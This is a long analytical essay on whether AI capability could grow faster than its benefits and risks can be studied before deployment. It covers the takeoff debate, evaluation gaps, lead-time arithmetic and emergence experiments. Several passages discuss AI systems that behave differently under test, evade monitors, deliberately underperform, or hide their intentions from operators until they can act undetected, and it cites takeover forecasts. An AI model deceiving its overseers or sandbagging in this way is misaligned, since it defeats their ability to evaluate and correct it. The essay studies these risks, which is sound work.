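# Whether AI capability could grow too fast for its benefits and risks to be studied before deployment

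## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide whether to deploy each new model. To decide well, they need data on what the model can do, whom it would benefit and what harm it could cause. Capability here means what an AI system can do when people prompt and equip it competently, even if nobody has yet asked it to. Some researchers argue that capability could grow too fast for anyone to gather enough of this data in time. Others reply that gains show up early, in smaller models, intermediate tests and steady trends, or that a company can hold a model back until the studies have finished.

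Several releases in 2025 illustrate the decision. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released new models that year with extra safeguards, because the models had enough knowledge of biology and related sciences to raise fears of weapons development. The companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models posed a risk, and they released them before anyone had settled the question. Scientists want the same abilities that raised these fears, such as designing experiments and finding faults in laboratory procedures. To weigh the risks against the benefits, a company would need to know how much further a novice gets towards a weapon with the model than with a search engine, and how much faster a research group works with it. Measuring either requires studies of people at work.

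Holding a model back also has drawbacks. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for its 2026 preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it expected important safety benefits from broad access, particularly to cybersecurity capabilities.

### From training run to release

A training run is the whole computation that trains a model. It begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, so that it makes fewer mistakes. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which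 the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises others. The reward may be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer.

During the training run, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can test it while training continues. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers typically alternate between reinforcement learning and evaluations until they are satisfied with the results.

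The developer then builds software around the model, such as a chat interface, filters and tools for searching the web or running programs. This step can greatly change capability without any new training. Barnett and Thiergart, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give an example from cybersecurity. In a test of finding and exploiting a common kind of software flaw, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of them. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they conclude that an evaluation establishes a lower bound on what the system can do.

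Deployment can be internal, where a company's own staff use the model, often to develop the next one, or external, where customers or the public use it. External users access the model through the company's servers or, if it is open-weight, by downloading the weights. The company can withdraw or restrict a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

| Point in the process | Data available | Who can gather them |
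|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Results from smaller and earlier models | The developer; the public, for released models |
| During the run | Evaluations of checkpoints | The developer; outside testers to whom it gives a checkpoint |
| Before internal use | Evaluations of the trained model with its tools | The developer; invited testers |
| During internal use | Effects on staff's work; incidents | The developer; assessors with deep access to its systems |
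| Before external release | Attacks on the safeguards; trials with volunteers | The developer; invited testers and researchers |
| After release | Actual use, benefits and harms | The developer, independent researchers, authorities and users |

"Observable in advance" can therefore mean observable to very different people. The developer sees the most and sees it first. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists several precautions, including an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use. This evaluation tests whether the model behaves as intended.

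Outside testers come next, if the developer invites them. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July and had preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR could therefore start studying the model's abilities about four weeks before the public could try them.

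Even with early access, outside testers cannot answer every question about a model. After its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that developers need to check whether continued training merely makes models better at evading the systems that monitor them. METR argues that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot settle this question, because answering it requires deep access to internal systems. Testers may also not have the version that customers will get. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly verify GPT-5.5's safeguards in their final configuration.

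The public has the least evidence about how fast AI capability is growing. As Bengio and colleagues note, leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they have released, so a trend based on public models lags behind the frontier. An apparent jump between public models may have looked gradual to the staff who tested the checkpoints. A growing share of the relevant data is also about the companies themselves. For example, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on analysing how much AI automation is accelerating capability growth inside a developer.

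### Four premises

Written out as an argument, the claim has four premises.

1. Capability can change greatly within a short period. The scores of successive released models bear on this, as do records from inside AI companies.
2. Nobody can foresee the change well enough. The relevant evidence includes theory and historical comparison, experiments on whether abilities appear abruptly in training, forecasts from smaller or unfinished training runs, and the record of forecasters.
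3. Useful studies take longer than that period. The length of real trials, surveys and evaluations is the evidence here.
4. The decision will not wait. The record of release decisions in 2025 and 2026 bears on this, together with the rules that companies and governments have set for themselves.

Much depends on what "well enough" means. A forecaster may correctly predict a model's average score and still not know whether the model can talk a beginner through a virology procedure. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* describes large models as improving mostly gradually across their skills as developers scale them up, while particular skills, such as complex arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have improved sharply and unexpectedly. If this is right, a model's general capability is easier to predict than the specific ability that a decision depends on.

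A study counts as useful if its result could change the deployment decision. A fast study doesn't always meet that standard. An automated test can finish within hours, for example, and the company may still not know what a novice could achieve with the model in a laboratory.

The premise that the decision to release a model will come before the studies are finished is a different kind of premise from the others, because people choose when to release a model. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. An agreement or a law could change this incentive.

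### Lead time and study time

Two durations tie the premises together. Lead time is the time between the first recognisable sign of a capability and the level at which it matters for a deployment decision. It shrinks as growth speeds up, and a more sensitive test lengthens it. Study time is the time that researchers need to design, run and report a study that could change the decision. If the study starts at the first sign, time runs out when

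study time > lead time + the delay that the decision-maker will accept.

This can happen in two ways. One is a jump, a gain much larger than the earlier trend on the same measure predicted. Lead time is then close to zero, and nobody has had a reason to begin a study. The other is growth that people foresee but that still outpaces their studies. Suppose that models in January can solve half of a set of laboratory problems, and that the trend points to expert level by June. If a year-long trial with volunteers starts in January, it will report the following January, seven months after the models reach the predicted level.

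Barnett and Thiergart draw a similar distinction for safety tests. Companies look for precursor abilities, which are weaker skills expected to appear before a dangerous one, and plan to take precautions when they find them. In the failure Barnett and Thiergart call "no warning period", the dangerous ability appears without the precursor or at the same time as it, perhaps because a single improvement produced both. In "evaluations too infrequent", the precursor appears first, but the dangerous ability follows sooner than expected, before the next scheduled test.

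The two problems need different remedies. Better forecasts help against a jump, but when a trial takes a year and the forecast gives five months' notice, they do little except prompt researchers to start the trial sooner. More frequent tests shorten the time between evaluations, but they cannot detect a precursor that never appears. Showing that AI progress is predictable answers the argument from a jump, but growth can still outrun study even when it is foreseen.

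Delay helps with both, if it begins early enough. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that thorough enough tests of a finished model could catch even a dangerous ability that appeared suddenly. The developer could then add safeguards or decide not to deploy the model, as long as nobody steals the weights. They do not think this is enough for a model that might act against its developers' intentions. Such a model could do damage during training or internal use, before the developer considers releasing it, so the developer needs the data earlier, when deciding whether to train the model or use it internally.

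### The evidence dilemma

The best-known official statement of the problem comes from the International AI Safety Report. Governments agreed to support the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. It summarises the science for policymakers and recommends no specific policies.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), by 96 experts, was published in January 2025 and describes an "evidence dilemma". Because advances are sometimes rapid and unexpected, policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without much scientific evidence. Acting early may lead to ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible, for instance after "sudden leaps in AI capabilities". The report mentions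 early-warning systems and requirements to show safety before release as ways to ease the dilemma.

Its example of a risk that emerged suddenly is cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. This doesn't necessarily show a jump in capability, because a risk can also grow suddenly when a convenient product reaches millions of people, even if the model inside it is only modestly better than its predecessor.

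A better example arose between the end of the writing period, on 5 December 2024, and the report's publication in January, when OpenAI shared early test results from a model named o3. In an added note, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. The result surprised these experts, but OpenAI had not yet released the model, so some time remained to study it. There was still no public information about what o3 could do in real work.

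By October 2025, the yearly schedule had become a problem. In the foreword to a shorter interim update, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explained that significant changes could occur within months and sometimes weeks, too quickly for a single annual publication. This is fair evidence of how slowly a large international review moves, but weaker evidence about the evaluation of a single model, which may take only weeks.

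The second edition, of February 2026, words the dilemma differently. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, while evidence on their risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". This puts less emphasis on surprise and more on capabilities advancing faster than the evidence, which is closer to the case of foreseen growth. The 2026 edition still states that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

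It adds a difficulty that more time would not fully remove, the "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. Tests often seem to overstate how useful a system will be, because real tasks are messier, and tests can also miss hazards. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models that had done well on benchmarks. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently.

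Testing also cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. As the Centre for Future Generations explains, a single lie in a hundred trials shows that a model can lie, but finding none doesn't rule it out. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some of a model's abilities become apparent only after a million people have used it.

This affects the premise about study time because some data do not exist until people use the system, however fast researchers work. A company can collect some of these data by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way, testing it during a preview and again after wider release, and reserving the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for trusted defenders. A staged release narrows the evaluation gap but does not close it, because a small group of selected users will not try everything the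 public would.

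## Arguments for and against a jump without warning

If AI capability jumps without warning, researchers will have no time to study it beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that AI will probably cross some threshold abruptly, and that earlier systems will have taught people little about what comes after. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the technique of training chatbots on people's preferences, has argued against this view since 2018. Both sides expect progress to become extremely fast at some point. They disagree about whether weaker but still powerful systems will come first, and how long people will have to study them.

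### How a small change could have a large effect

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI progress looks incremental on some measures. But they argue that a gradual change in a cause can have an abrupt effect, as in nuclear fission. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one further neutron, but runs away if it leads to slightly more than one, although the physics of each collision is the same.

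A very small change can cause a jump. Suppose a nuclear reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons. After 1,000 generations, practically none remain if each generation is 0.99 times the size of the last, but there are about 21 million if each is 1.01 times the size.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that human evolution crossed a threshold of this kind. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans have travelled to the moon. They argue that if intelligence had a threshold for humans, it probably has one for AI. They don't claim to know what the crucial change was, but it may have been language, abstract concepts, or several abilities that each had to become good enough.

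AI models can grow by a factor of three or four very quickly. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. These figures also count against the analogy with chimpanzees and humans, because model size tripled more than four times between GPT-2 and GPT-3 without opening a comparable gap. If there is a threshold, size alone probably doesn't determine where it lies.

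A jump could also come from fixing a weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding current systems back, and that fixing them could make the other abilities much more useful. Suppose a task requires five abilities, all of which must work, and a model's first four each work 95% of the time. If the fifth works 10% of the time, the model completes the task 8% of the time. If a new method raises the fifth to 90%, the model completes the task 73% of the time, which would look like a jump to someone who had tested only the whole task. Testing each ability separately would have shown that the fifth was the main obstacle, but not when a developer would fix it.

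The remaining mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. In an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky sketches how this could happen inside a company. In his scenario, staff use a system on a dozen internal experiments, then use its successor to improve itself. They see good results and give it ten times as much computing power, all without the public knowing. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that uncontrollably powerful AI could arrive within a year of AI automating AI research.

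The research group AI Impacts replies to each of these arguments in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. On self-improvement, the group says that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast and far enough to dominate events. It adds that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it could look much like one to people living through it. The group would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of the loop pointed to very fast growth. Some relevant measurements now exist. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic develops its AI about twice as quickly as it did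 a year earlier.

### Why tests of weaker systems might mislead

If a threshold exists, data gathered below it may not describe a system above it. A threshold need not surprise people who understand it. The builders of the first nuclear reactor had a theory of the chain reaction and could calculate roughly how large the pile had to be. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in If Anyone Builds It that nobody understands intelligence this well. A researcher examining today's models cannot tell whether crossing a threshold would take another tripling in size or a decade of new science.

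Benefits could be just as hard to judge in advance. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky discusses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He says the first version clearly foreshadowed the second, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining a protein's shape. A laboratory that had carefully measured how much time the first version saved would have learned little about the value of AlphaFold 2.

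Yudkowsky's greater concern is how an AI system with its own goals would behave. He imagines one that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would do nothing harmful, because the operators would probably catch it. A slightly more capable system, certain that it could hide everything, would no longer have that reason to behave well. More tests of the weaker system would not reveal this, because good behaviour would still be the safer course in every test.

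He expects people to misread the early signs. A system that only partly understood its situation might start avoiding actions its operators disliked. The operators would probably take this as evidence that their training had worked, and they would use the same methods on the next system with more confidence.

This argument applies to systems that understand their circumstances and act strategically, so it is much stronger for some kinds of data than for others. A trial that measures how much a model helps novices in a laboratory does not depend on the model's plans, unless the model deliberately performs badly. Its result will go out of date as models improve, but it still gives a minimum for what later models can do. Barnett and Thiergart's distinction between misuse by people and models that act against their developers' intentions therefore matters here too, because lessons about misuse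 should carry over better than lessons about a model's intentions.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano set out his reply in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", which Yudkowsky comments on almost line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, with economic and military effects almost as great as those of the better one. People would therefore have experience of the problems by the time the most powerful systems arrived.

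He turned this into a prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3% annual growth, while doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19%. If he is right, governments would have unmistakable evidence of AI's power well before the fastest growth began.

On human evolution, Christiano points out that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for being useful in the ways that humans value. A trait can change very quickly when selection has not been acting on it. AI developers, by contrast, work directly on making systems useful. If an easy change could make a chimpanzee-level system vastly more useful, they would probably find it early and improve it in small steps.

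The number of people looking for improvements also matters. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky later discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016. Christiano said rapid progress at Go was possible because there had been extremely little investment in it. Easy gains accumulate when hardly anyone is working on a problem, and the first serious team can collect them all at once, whereas many well-funded teams would take each gain as it appeared.

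AI Impacts similarly argues that if more computing hardware brings outsized gains, developers will already be using a great deal of it by the time they approach human-level AI. For hardware to cause a sudden leap, there would have to be some reason they had left such a cheap improvement unused.

These arguments give good grounds to expect steady progress in abilities that companies compete on, such as programming, but much less reason to expect it in abilities that nobody is trying to improve. No company trains a chatbot to help novices make pathogens, so any improvement at this is a side effect of training for something else. By Christiano's own reasoning, such an ability can change quickly while the abilities companies are working on improve smoothly. Only a company that anticipates the side effect can reduce the danger by measuring it directly.

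### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky accepts that an earlier and slightly worse system nearly always exists, but denies that it necessarily gives useful warning. He notes in Yudkowsky and Christiano that an almost critical pile existed before the first nuclear reactor became critical, but only an hour before. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but the prototypes did not fly at a slightly lower speed.

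He also rejects the inference that similar technology will have similar effects. An AI system might contain 19 of the 20 ideas behind a later one without having 95% of its ability. AlphaGo added little new technology to what already existed, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. A real gain in ability may also have no effect until it passes some external barrier. In 2021, Yudkowsky observed that people could already design a vaccine in a day. An AI that did so in an hour would change little, because most of the remaining time went to approval and production.

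On evolution, Yudkowsky thinks Christiano has explained why the human case might differ without showing that it does. He argues that a fairly small number of genetic changes gave humans abilities across a huge range of fields, including some no ancestor had faced, so there must be designs in which a small modification yields a great deal of general ability, whether or not evolution was "aiming" at usefulness. He allows that large neural networks may follow a somewhat smoother path, because their training picks up many shallow patterns across broad areas before anything deeper.

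Yudkowsky's examples show that a close predecessor does not guarantee a long warning, but they don't show that short warnings are usual. He presents his story of a self-improving system only as a possibility that Christiano's premise doesn't rule out. Christiano claims that warning is likely, so a few exceptions do not refute him. But continuous progress can still be fast, as it was in the hour before the first reactor became critical. Progress can pass through every intermediate level and leave researchers only hours to study each one.

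Yudkowsky adds that institutions may fail to act on a warning. He writes that the waves of Covid-19 were smooth and quite predictable in the short term, but the US drug regulator kept working slowly and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories. Christiano had expected that people would already be alarmed when very powerful AI arrived. The pandemic suggests that public alarm does not always lead to rapid, well-directed action. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI company could run a study that it had already planned.

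### The record of other technologies

Both sides can partly check their arguments against history. AI Impacts looked for jumps in the progress of other technologies, which it calls discontinuities. It measures each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the new level. By this measure, the performance of chess programs jumped in 2007 by a little more than five years of progress at the earlier rate.

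AI Impacts concluded that single advances worth more than about ten years of past progress were rare on measures that people care about. It had verified around five such advances and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished searching. It therefore judged any particular large jump to be quite unlikely, before considering anything special about AI.

A reader can't calculate a rate from these five cases without knowing how many trends AI Impacts searched and how it chose them. Researchers who begin with famous inventions will find too many jumps, because people remember dramatic advances. They will find too few if they rely on measures with long records, because a technology that appears suddenly has no record from before its invention. The number of jumps also depends on the trend line. Most technologies have sped up at some time, and a straight line through the early years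 makes later progress look more abrupt than a curve does. AI Impacts says it used judgement to decide how to extrapolate.

AI Impacts also excludes cases in which a measure starts from zero. The number of scooters of a particular model goes from zero to one on the day the factory makes the first, which is an infinitely large jump when measured in years of past progress. Excluding such cases makes sense for scooters, but it would also exclude an ability that no earlier AI system had. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability should also show up on some broader, older measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. That may hold for economic value, but it is less convincing for a rare and dangerous skill, which could matter a great deal without moving any broad measure.

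The group considered several further reasons why AI might be an exception and found none of them compelling.

| Argument for a jump | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|
| Intelligence may rest on one simple idea | People have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare |
| Once a developer has built one AI system, it can make huge numbers of copies | Other software is just as easy to copy, and the copies usually replace something only slightly worse |
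| The first AGI may start at a high level | Technologies rarely start high on a measure that matters |
| A system that matches humans at their best skills and their worst will be far better than humans at some things | People can use an uneven system alongside human workers before it replaces anyone |

AI Impacts calls the matter an open question, and many specialists disagree with its view. Its threshold of ten years of past progress is also very high for decisions about deployment. A one-year jump would be too small to count among the group's rare cases, but it would remove a year of lead time, so a study that needed eight months might not finish in time. A five-year jump, like the one in chess, would leave too little time for nearly any study. The historical record is therefore better evidence against a single leap from modest to overwhelmingly powerful AI than against smaller jumps that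 could disrupt a research timetable.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a reason for calm that holds even if capability grows suddenly. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. A new method has little effect on the world until someone turns it into a product and organisations change how they work to use it. This process, known as diffusion, is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals and banks, for example, have to test a system, satisfy regulators and retrain staff. Even if a developer announced a far more capable model tomorrow, most decisions about using it would be spread over many years, so researchers could study the early users before the rest had to decide.

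Scott Alexander expects capable AI much sooner than most sceptics do, but thinks it could spread slowly. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he estimates how long it would take to get from an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs. But he notes that AI has so far spread faster than personal computers did in nearly every way, and that a sufficiently capable AI might be very good at organising its own adoption.

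In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) himself says the framework is correct and useful unless and until some discontinuity occurs, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. So the framework does not claim that slow diffusion would protect people from every possible jump. Narayanan does not seem to think recursive self-improvement is likely to cause trouble soon, since one part of the talk is titled "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement".

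The best objection is that AI companies can start using a new model themselves on the day training ends. A developer that wants the model to write code and run experiments has no outside customer to persuade and little to reorganise. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round of improvement then leaves less time to verify a model before it helps to build the next one. Slow adoption by hospitals does not lengthen that time. Misuse does not require wide adoption either, since a single skilled criminal with access may be enough.

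Slow diffusion also makes it harder to learn from experience. If few organisations use a model, there is little data about its benefits and harms in ordinary work. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in his dispute with Christiano. He expects regulation and institutional reluctance to keep weaker AI from noticeably raising world output, so that economic growth looks normal until very powerful AI arrives. If he is right, researchers who waited for economic data to confirm what AI can do would find out too late.

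Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for external deployment in regulated fields, where a model's benefits can be large and a delay of some years is normal. It is weakest for the decision to use a new model in AI research, which could make every later decision more urgent.

### What Christiano expected in November 2026

Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual progress, no longer thinks it leaves much time. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, speaking for himself. He opened the first lecture by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and determine what happens on Earth, and that people could no longer stop them. According to the summary published with the lectures, he expects much faster gains in capability within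 a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics.

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes Christiano as saying in the second lecture that the current pace cannot last indefinitely, but that there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown within the next four years. He told the audience that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning research is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power. But it also attracts much more money, because AI companies want to automate it.

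Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports an OpenAI board member's figures from a test by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The test uses freelance jobs that take about ten hours. A year earlier, AI systems had completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably, and by November they completed about 40%. A year-long study begun when the score was below 2% would have described a very different generation of systems from the one available when the study ended.

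The other figure is his estimate of the chance that progress will keep accelerating. Over two months he raised it from 50% to about two-thirds, while describing the data as low-confidence. That moves the odds from even to about 2 to 1, which is the right change after seeing evidence that is twice as likely if acceleration continues as if it does not. The change is moderate, and it leaves about a one-third chance that acceleration will not continue.

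Christiano made a bolder forecast on a podcast the same month. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), a blog post, quotes him as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Superintelligence here means AI much better than humans at almost everything. Christiano also admitted that progress had been far faster than he had predicted. These are one expert's subjective estimates, and he told his audience in Toronto that his figures for takeover did not come from a quantitative model. But they show that a person can expect a weaker system before every stronger one and still doubt that anyone will have time to study the weaker one.

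### How acceleration uses up lead time

A little arithmetic makes this clearer. Suppose that capability on some measure doubles every *D* days. Researchers get their first warning at one level, and the level that matters for a decision is *K* times higher. After *t* days, capability has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to *K* and solving for *t* gives

lead time = *D* × log₂(*K*).

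The logarithm is the number of doublings between the warning and the level that matters. If *K* = 8, for example, the warning might come when a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and the decision might depend on tasks that take eight hours. Those levels are three doublings apart.

METR's measurements of the length of task that models can complete give two possible values for *D*, about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. In a third case, the first doubling takes 89 days and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The table compares these cases with a study that needs 240 days and starts at the first warning. The 20%, the length of the study and the values of *K* are invented for illustration.

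| Growth | Time for three doublings | Lead time | Result of a 240-day study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 196 days | 196 + 196 + 196 | 588 days | 348 days early |
| Doubles every 89 days | 89 + 89 + 89 | 267 days | 27 days early |
| First doubling takes 89 days, each later one 20% less | 89 + 71 + 57 | About 217 days | About 23 days late |

In the accelerating case, capability passes through every level between the warning and the level that matters, without jumping. A forecaster who knew about the 20% could have predicted the dates exactly. The study still finishes too late, when capability is about 11 times the warning level because the next doubling is already half complete.

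A forecaster who assumed a constant doubling time of 89 days would notice the error only gradually, because the first doubling would arrive on schedule. The second would arrive on about day 160 instead of day 178. The study would then have 80 days left, and the company could delay its decision by a few weeks or ask for interim results, but it could not recover the time already spent.

This pattern cannot continue forever. If each doubling took 20% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 445 days, and shortages of chips, money or electricity would break the pattern long before that. But the calculation only requires the pattern to hold for three doublings.

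An earlier warning adds more time when growth is accelerating, because earlier doublings take longer. If a more sensitive test detects the capability one doubling sooner, *K* is 16. With a constant doubling time of 89 days, this adds 89 days. In the accelerating case, it adds about 111 days, so the lead time rises from 217 to about 328 days and the 240-day study finishes with almost three months to spare. An unforeseen jump can cancel the gain. If the next model skips three of the four doublings as soon as the warning appears, only one remains, and capability reaches the level that matters before the study is half finished.

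## Experiments on whether abilities appear abruptly in training

Researchers can test part of the dispute about jumps in ability directly, by training the same small model hundreds of times or testing its checkpoints throughout a training run, and recording when it acquires an ability. The abrupt appearance of an ability, either as models grow or as one model trains, is called emergence. The debate about emergence began with comparisons between finished models of different sizes and has since moved to what happens during training.

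### Abilities that small models lacked

A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). As developers make models larger, loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve, which researchers describe with a formula called a scaling law. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected abilities that did not follow such a curve. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it.

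One example was a test of short sums, such as adding three-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion parameters scored much higher. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump only at 68 billion parameters, with about five times as much training computation. The threshold therefore depended on the model and its training as well as on the task.

Another example, the Word in Context test, misled experts. It asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its full size of 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later scored above chance without the design changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

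Some techniques also worked only in large models. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow written instructions improved much larger models but made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, although other researchers soon got the same training to work in smaller models. So a technique may fail in a small model because the model is too small or because nobody has yet found the right way to apply it.

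### The argument that scoring creates the jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that all-or-nothing scoring produces much of the effect. If a task has *L* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then

probability of completing the task = *p*^*L*.

The table works this out for a task with ten steps.

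| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right | Average successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 11 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 35 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 60 |

When accuracy on each step rises from 0.50 to 0.80, success on the whole task rises by only 11 percentage points. Raising accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 adds another 49 points. A model's underlying skill can therefore improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the change look even more abrupt, because a model with a success rate of 0.1% will usually score zero on 100 questions.

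Schaeffer and his co-authors tested whether abilities appear abruptly in four versions of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong digits instead of requiring the whole answer to be correct, the sharp rise in performance with model size became smooth. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more questions, even the smallest version scored above chance. The choice of models can also create apparent jumps. They left out the 13-billion-parameter version, so the two largest had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. A gradual rise across that gap can look sudden.

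They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported there appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model's preferred option was correct. They also deliberately made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

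Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved while scores were still near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because no one could use it to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

### What the reply leaves standing

A working program or a complete laboratory protocol requires every step to be right. For someone who needs one, a model that succeeds 60% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 11% of the time, even if accuracy on each step has risen only from 0.80 to 0.95. The same is true for someone trying to cause harm. The 2023 reply shows that researchers could often have predicted the rise in success by measuring accuracy on each step, but usefulness still rises just as fast.

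Measuring the steps requires knowing what they are, and it may still give a poor estimate of how often a model completes the whole task. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. Suppose a model gets 90% of all steps right. If its errors are independent, it completes about 35% of ten-step tasks. If all its errors fall in the same tenth of the tasks, it completes 90%. Accuracy on each step is therefore not enough to predict how many tasks the model completes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by measuring the probability a model assigns to each token of an expert's solution, which can reveal differences between models that all fail the task.

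Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examined MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many academic subjects, and a similar test called C-Eval, using the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. Performance on both tests still began to improve only after the model's general loss had fallen below a certain level. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey published in October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

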